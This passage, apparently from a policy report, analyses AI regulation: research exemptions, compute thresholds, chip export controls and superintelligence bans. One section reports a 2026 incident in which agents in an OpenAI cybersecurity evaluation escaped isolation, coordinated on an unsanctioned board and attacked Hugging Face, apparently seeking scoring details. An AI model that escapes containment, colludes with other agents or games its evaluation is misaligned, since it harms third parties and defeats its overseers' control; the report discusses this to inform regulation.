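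General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, because it applies to them only when a provider places them on the market. Its definition of such models excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses one model to write code for the next could claim this exemption. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote, though it may be the company's strongest argument.

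Such a company might also invoke Article 2(6) by calling its work scientific research, a term the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented research. By analogy, Article 2(6) would cover small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not a system that speeds up work on the company's next product. A court could equally rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, whose recitals give scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. Even then, the exemption would not cover a system that also serves a commercial aim, because research must be its "sole purpose".

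Proving that a system is used for research can be difficult. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) describes a hypothetical organisation that uses a risk model to decide whom to investigate, "if only to see what the results would be". The people it investigates might never learn that the model existed, let alone challenge the claim that this was research.

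Meszaros and colleagues list other possible ways to avoid the rules, all hypothetical. A Belgian company might hire an Indian one to test its model on patients in India, or submit one part of a diagnostic system for approved testing while keeping the rest "in the lab". They expect these tricks to fail because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU. That seems right for the divided system but doubtful for the Indian trial, because nobody needs to use its results in Europe until the product is ready. The product would still have to comply before going on sale in the EU, but the Act would not have protected the patients in the trial.

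In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promises to prioritize guidance on both exemptions, after requests that mentioned medicines and medical devices in particular.

### Research under the convention and American state laws

The Council of Europe's convention, which is not yet in force, has a single exemption for research. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption therefore depends on what a test might do to people, regardless of where it happens. Testing a system in silent mode in a clinic would directly raise the question of patients' privacy. The convention has no equivalent of Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, so a scientific purpose does not exempt a finished research tool.

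California's SB 53 has no exemption for academic research. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above its computing threshold, and its heavier duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large universities exceed that revenue, so only the computing threshold keeps them out. The law does not count giving a model to an outsider as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Large developers must also assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office.

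New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of "large developers" to the extent that they were engaging in academic research. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Such an exemption matters little for now, because very few universities, if any, could afford to train a model large enough to need it.

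### Harm before release

The case for exempting research rests partly on academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, and partly on the cost of compliance. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document its data and design, and plan for failures and cyberattacks. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million. A doctoral student training a neural network to detect melanoma has neither the staff nor the money to comply, and a network that only sorts stored photographs poses almost no risk to the public. Meszaros and colleagues add that strict enforcement could push research towards countries with looser rules.

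The argument about exposure assumes that an experiment stays in the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many researchers publish their models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mostly to have been looking for information on how the evaluation was scored. No one had released these agents to the public, and the testing itself caused the harm.

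The EU's exemptions fit this case badly. Article 2(8) exempts the testing of unreleased models, except in real-world conditions, which means trials of a system for its intended purpose. Nobody intended this system to leave the laboratory, so a literal reading could exempt even an accidental escape. OpenAI would have a weaker claim to the exemption if the agents ran on a model already on the EU market. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. But that duty applies only to models that eventually reach the market, and a company may never release its most dangerous one.

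The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This appears to be the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules, judging by the Euronews headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

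SB 53 applies before release, but even its duty to report incidents fits the break-in poorly. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The other category that might fit applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in supports making the exemption depend on what a model can do during an experiment, since 700 agents able to attack a company's servers are dangerous whether or not anyone plans to sell them. It is a poor argument for regulating the melanoma network, which can only label photographs.

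## How do computing thresholds decide which models are covered?

A law that depends on what a model can do can't be applied until someone has built and tested the model, so legislators have used the number of operations in training as a stand-in. That number has tracked ability fairly well. When engineers train the same kind of network with more computing, it predicts text better, by an amount they can forecast.

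### Counting the operations

For a language model, the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each example becomes

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the training computation in FLOP, *N* the number of weights (also called parameters) and *D* the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. To predict each token, the computer multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. That takes about four more.

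Training a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Users could hardly tell the two models apart, but the EU's AI Act presumes that only the second poses systemic risk, because its threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer who wants to avoid the extra duties can simply stop training a little early.

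The formula is rough. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models *N* is the number of weights in use. The computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, must be counted separately.

Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days, so a company that has reserved them for two months knows that it can cross the threshold. EU law uses this predictability to require early notice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

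### The lines in current law

| Law | Line | Effect of exceeding it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Suggests a general-purpose model, if the model also produces certain outputs | In use since August 2025; not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Act presumes systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
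| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations" | Model is a "frontier model" | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations | Model is a "frontier model" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The lowest threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission associates it with a model of one billion weights trained on a large dataset, which by the formula would have to contain about 17 trillion tokens. A working paper had proposed 10<sup>22</sup>, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so the Commission raised the threshold tenfold before anyone had to comply with it. The threshold is only indicative, so a model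 above it may be too specialised to count as general-purpose, and one below it may still qualify.

California's threshold uses the same number and unit as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. Under SB 53, the total includes computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. New York's legislature at first required both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

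Researchers often start from somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the original has systemic risk and its total is unknown, the limit is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A university could therefore use 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to retrain such a model without taking on a provider's duties. By the hardware estimate above, that would take 10,000 chips nine days.

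### What the count leaves out

The EU Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Engineers don't normally count an assignment, which copies a number, as an operation. Following the definition literally would raise a model's operation count, though probably nobody will calculate it that way.

The EU's threshold doesn't count arithmetic on whole numbers. Developers often convert a finished model to integers so that it runs more efficiently, but they seldom train one that way, so the gap matters little at present. If integer training became practical, a developer could do the same amount of computation and report a much smaller total to the EU. California's threshold prevents this by counting integer operations too. Neither threshold fits chips that don't compute in discrete arithmetic operations, such as some brain-inspired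 hardware.

The definition counts every floating-point operation equally, regardless of how many digits the numbers have, but chips process shorter numbers faster. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers usually doubles the speed, and increases it 4.4-fold on Nvidia's Rubin chips. A developer who switches to the shorter format can perform several times as many operations for the same money, but each may contribute less to learning. The operation count may therefore rise faster than the model's ability.

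The largest omission is computing outside training. Recital 111 of the Act counts computing used to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. It doesn't count the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, although many models do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. None of these laws sets a limit on a company's total computing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably went to small experiments to find better training methods. A company can run thousands of these experiments without any single model coming near a threshold.

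### How better algorithms move research below the line

Better training methods let researchers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this software progress as a shift in the curve that relates training computation to capability. A legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations doesn't adjust for that shift.

The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, a halving every 16 months. For more recent systems, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an efficiency gain of threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and tests on a common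 scale, to compare models that had never been run on the same test, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, an ability that once took *C*<sub>0</sub> operations takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. EU legislators settled on 10<sup>25</sup> in December 2023, three years ago. The table shows how many operations it would take now to reach an ability that needed 10<sup>25</sup> then.

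| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Needed in December 2026 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | *International AI Safety Report* | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.3 years |

At the sixfold rate, an equally able successor to a 2023 model that the Act would have presumed to pose systemic risk would now fall below even the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold for general-purpose models. California's threshold is higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An ability that needed that much computing when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today.

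Cost falls even faster, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. At an assumed $2 per hour for each chip in the earlier example, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million. If both trends continued, matching the result would cost $1.8 million a year later and $230,000 after two years. A large research grant could pay for that, and no computing threshold would apply to the laboratory.

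Some of the assumptions behind these sums are doubtful, including that the rate is known and steady. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how quickly newer models matched older ones between 2023 and 2025, and found efficiency gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used vast computing to make up for poor efficiency. The objection seems right. Three years of 60-fold gains would reduce 10<sup>25</sup> operations to about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which a single chip could perform in a day and a half, and nobody trains a model as good as GPT-4 with so little computing.

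*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also criticises the lower estimates. It points out that three sources agree on a halving time of six to eight months but measure different things. Two concern training, and the essay calls both misleading. The third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because companies distil large models into small ones. Distilling a model requires a larger one that has already been trained, so the small model's own operation count understates the computation needed to produce it.

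The calculations also assume that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many past improvements helped more at larger scale. If so, the big companies gain most, and the computing power that a laboratory well below the threshold needs falls more slowly than the table suggests. A laboratory also has to know the new methods, which companies often keep secret. Scores on general tests may not track the abilities that worry legislators, such as breaking into computer networks.

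Evidence from one leading company suggests that some of the world's best models already fall outside California's definition of a "frontier model". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training trends on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. backslashN reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

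This doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53. Kaplan's statement covers most of its models, but Nesov thinks the largest may have exceeded the threshold, and one such model is enough to bring the company under the law. Duties tied to a particular frontier model, such as publishing a report when releasing it, don't apply to models below the threshold, though the EU's lower threshold still covers any that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nesov also suggests that newer methods need about a third as much computing. He guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If so, matching it would now take about 10<sup>26</sup>, and California's threshold would still cover the kind of model it was meant to, but only barely.

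Kaplan adds that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing Claude models took. Only someone with the training records can apply a computing threshold precisely, and a regulator will usually have to get those records from the developer.

### Filters, designation and amendment

Defenders of thresholds reply that they are only a filter. Regulators can't examine every model, so they use an easy measure to pick out the ones worth examining. The EU Act uses its threshold this way. The provider of a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. SB 53 has no such procedure, so training compute alone decides whether a model is covered.

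A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models, and rebuttal doesn't fix that. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, he objected that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He later signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as the bill he vetoed.

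The EU, unlike California, has an answer to Newsom's objection. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider test results, the quality of the training data and the number of users. But it first has to notice the model, and providers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone. Most must keep technical documents, including a record of the computing used, and hand them over on request. Developers of free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from that duty, so the Commission may have the least information about models that anyone can download. The power also applies only to general-purpose models, which excludes many scientific ones.

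To be designated, a model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year. A model that matches the best of 2023 probably no longer qualifies on capability. A rising standard makes sense for hacking if defenders have better models than attackers, but it makes less sense for help with making a pathogen, because that help is no less dangerous when a newer model gives better help.

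The Commission must adjust the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold when technology requires it, but the direction depends on what the threshold is for. It should rise as companies build larger models if the aim is to single out the most advanced ones, and fall as methods improve if the aim is to keep catching a particular dangerous ability. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, the second aim would require lowering it by a factor of six every year. A threshold lowered at that rate would by now be below 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and universities and small companies would face duties written for a few very large companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that treaty inspectors would likewise have to monitor more and more computing to detect the same ability.

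In California, only the legislature can change the computing threshold. A draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, the first by 1 January 2027. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces separate recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, so coverage would depend less on a computing threshold.

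Some researchers would rather measure the trained model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so a limit based on it would not become outdated as algorithms improve, the way a FLOP limit does. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at writing code or solving scientific problems.

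## What do export controls list, and what do they leave out?

Export controls on AI chips depend on figures in the manufacturer's datasheet, so, unlike computing thresholds, they don't require anyone to see a developer's training records.

Product regulation such as the EU AI Act sets conditions for selling or using something, often including tests and documents. An export control applies when an item, or information about how to make it, goes abroad or reaches a foreigner. Nobody has to show that the item is safe. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. For example, an American laboratory can use any number of H100s, Nvidia chips that many companies use to train AI, without a licence, but it needs one to send even a single chip to a country such as China.

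Governments publish lists of the items they control and describe most of them by technical parameters. An unlisted item can usually be exported without a licence, unless the buyer is under sanctions or a catch-all control on dangerous uses applies. The flood network isn't on any list, so its developers can send it almost anywhere, though they may need a licence to export the chip they trained it on.

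### Classification numbers and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Commerce Control List is the main American list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, maintains it and gives each entry a five-character classification number. In 4E001, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as Base's *ECCN 4E001* explains. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods.

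Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, agree by consensus on a common list. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and each member writes the list into its own law. In December 2005 the members agreed on a new formula for measuring a computer's performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it in the United States the following April. The formula measures performance in weighted teraflops, each roughly a trillion operations per second. The limit for ordinary computers rose from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops around 2023. Without such increases, the list would gradually come to cover machines that any business can buy.

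The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can veto a new control. The United States wrote its AI chip control, 3A090, on its own without waiting for consensus. In September 2024 it also acted outside Wassenaar, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* added semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items that partner countries were controlling too.

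### How the AI chip entry works

Entry 3A090 covers many kinds of integrated circuit, including graphics processors (GPUs), "neural processors" and chips that compute inside their memory, so renaming a chip does little to avoid the controls. Since October 2023, coverage has depended mainly on two figures defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

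Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. MacTOPS is how many trillion of these operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Datasheet speeds usually count both already, so an exporter can usually just multiply the datasheet speed by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

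An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, uses the same figure as its unit of computing capacity. Multiplying by bit length also addresses a weakness of FLOP thresholds, because a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP at either precision.

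Performance density is

density = TPP / applicable die area.

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only computing dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 15,824 / 814, or 19.4.

A data-centre chip falls into the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if it has either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
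- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The H100 passes both tests easily. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker chips, which have either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The 2023 rule let exporters send these to China after notifying the bureau, which could still object.

The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 800 mm² into two. Each half has a TPP of 2,500, but its density is still 6.25, so 3A090.a covers both. Quarters, each with a TPP of 1,250, would escape. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that chips on the same circuit board count together, so the quarters would have to stay on separate boards. It thinks officials wanted to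 lower the TPP limit to 1,600 regardless of density, but that would have covered gaming chips and discontinued models.

The remaining test exists because of gaming chips. The entry doesn't cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Relabelling might work only here, since a company can change its advertising without changing the chip. But the company would also have to show that it hadn't designed the chip for data centres, and according to CSET, features such as a high-bandwidth socket count as evidence that it had.

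### How Nvidia designed chips around the limits

The original entry, from October 2022, covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 by a similar formula. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a limit that ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records. The second requirement made sense because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But Nvidia could keep a chip outside the entry by staying below either threshold.

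Nvidia's A100 met both limits narrowly, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600. Nvidia had a strong reason to find a substitute, because an earlier ban in August 2022 had put an expected $400 million in quarterly Chinese sales at risk (Fortune, 2023). It produced the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. Nvidia then made the H800 from the H100. Fudzilla, citing a Reuters source, puts the H800's transfer rate at about half the H100's.

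*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the chips inside these products as basically identical to the banned ones. Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on 64-bit numbers, which many physical simulations need but which hardly matters for training AI. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip with more than three times the TPP of the banned A100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on about two thousand H800s.

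In October 2023 the bureau concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the transfer-rate test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and both chips needed one. In one passage of its commentary, the bureau says it kept the test, but the text of the entry doesn't contain it. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that a senior official had confirmed that the A800 and H800 were the targets.

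Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the change as a message to chip designers not to develop powerful chips for China, because the rules would be updated to cover them. Nvidia still made another model for China, the H20. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) cites public specifications showing that the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the limit of 2,400.

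A chip with a total processing performance above 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, which is performance divided by die area, reaches 3.2. The H20 therefore had to stay below that density as well. It has about 41 per cent fewer processing units than the H100. If Nvidia used the same die and left the rest of its circuits idle, the idle silicon still counts towards the area, and the density is 2.9.

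| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 entry | October 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,824 | About half the H100's | 19.4 | Outside | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | About 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

Since the transfer rate no longer counted under the export controls, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, but TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but quite good for answering users' questions.

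The American government responded in April 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence, then relented within months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy further. Officials now consider applications to send the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse. According to Compute Law Blog, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify, so memory now counts. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. Less than three years after Nvidia limited the H20's performance to keep it off the control list, the company could apply to sell China a far better chip that was on the list.

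### Renting chips abroad

Companies that can't import a chip may be able to rent one over the internet. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power this way wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore rent unmodified H100s in Malaysia and train a model on them without any chip entering China.

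The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the remote rental of advanced chips without declaring that renting is an export. It requires a licence for supplying the chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. Centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

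Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so up to 758 of them stay below the threshold. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about four days to perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and nearly thirteen months to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. A Chinese university could still rent enough chips for most academic research, but a company trying to match the leading models would find training very slow.

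The threshold applies to the combined total for "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them, so renting 700 chips in each of several places does not always avoid it. A laboratory could still run unrelated experiments at separate sites, but using the sites for a single training run would probably link them.

The bureau left out commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, because it considers them less of a threat. That exemption depends on how a system is used, so a supplier needs to know what its customers' customers are doing. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there that meet reporting conditions.

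Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". The change doesn't affect which chips 3A090 covers, because that depends on their TPP and performance density.

### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau extended its controls from chips to models. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of "closed" models, meaning those whose developers haven't published them. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the licence requirements as global. The entry applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold with the same weaknesses as other computing thresholds.

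Leaving out published weights was practical, because licensing can't control who gets a file that anyone can download. But it meant that a developer who couldn't send its weights to one foreign partner could avoid the control by publishing them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Department of Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations, so for eighteen months exporters had a written requirement that the agency in charge had promised not to enforce. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General in November 2025 to determine whether the press release was itself legally a rule.

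The bureau says it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091. No entry now lists model weights as such, although catch-all controls could still apply to a particular transfer. An American company needs a licence to send an H100 to Beijing, but it may not need one to send a model trained on thousands of H100s.

### Published work and fundamental research

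Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never crosses a border. If an engineer in Texas explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the next office, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". If this rule applied to all information, university seminars would be very hard to run. Two exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations prevent this.

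Section 734.7 excludes published information and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Material in journals, at open conferences or on free websites qualifies. Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise during or result from fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The policy dates from a 1985 directive by President Reagan.

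Universities rely on these exclusions because they employ and teach many foreigners. Without them, a professor might need to check each student's nationality against each topic before a group meeting. After the October 2022 rules restricted Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, one commenter feared that "support" might include teaching Chinese students in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in 2023 to state in the rule that the restriction doesn't cover published information or fundamental research.

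Research loses its protection as fundamental research if a sponsor has the right to approve or block publication. The sponsor may still delay publication briefly to file a patent or remove its own secrets. The exclusions also don't cover controlled information that comes from outside. If a chipmaker lends a university its confidential designs, the designs remain controlled even though the university will publish its results. And because the exclusions cover only information and software, a laboratory still needs a licence to send a listed chip to a collaborator in Shanghai.

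Losing the protection often has little effect, because usually only listed technology needs a licence, and most AI methods aren't listed. A secret improvement to the flood network would be unlisted, for example, while a secret design for a chip with a TPP of 5,000 would need a licence.

Making a model's weights freely available takes them outside American export regulations, but uploading them could end the model's research exemption under the EU AI Act. A researcher working in both jurisdictions could face both effects from the same release.

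### The technologies considered in 2018

The United States once considered listing far more AI research. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. In November that year, the bureau asked for comments on fourteen broad categories. The AI category included neural networks and deep learning, with "brain modelling" as an example, as well as computer vision, speech processing and other large fields. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine, were a separate category.

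The notice imposed no controls. The bureau also said it didn't want to extend its authority to cover work already outside the regulations, such as fundamental research.

Very little of the AI category became law in that form. In January 2020 the bureau began controlling one narrow kind of software, which trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. It requested comments on brain-computer interfaces again in October 2021 and held a public conference on them in February 2023. It does not seem to have added an entry for either these interfaces or brain modelling. In 2024 it did add entries for quantum computing and 3D printing, which were also in the 2018 notice.

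One likely reason is that "brain modelling" names a field of study, while a control list has to name something an exporter can check. The bureau had TPP for chips, but no comparable number separates a worrying model of the brain from a harmless one. An older entry does list "neural computers", but describes them by how they imitate neurons instead of by their speed. Even if the bureau listed brain-modelling technology, most academic work on it would remain outside the controls, because neuroscientists usually publish their models. Mainly companies that keep their models secret would need licences.

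## How do proposed bans on superintelligence define what is forbidden?

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, have defined it by what a system could do, whatever technique its developers use. They do this because a ban has to work before anyone builds superintelligence, and because it has no specifications like the datasheet figures that export officials use to control chips. None of their proposals is law yet.

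The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

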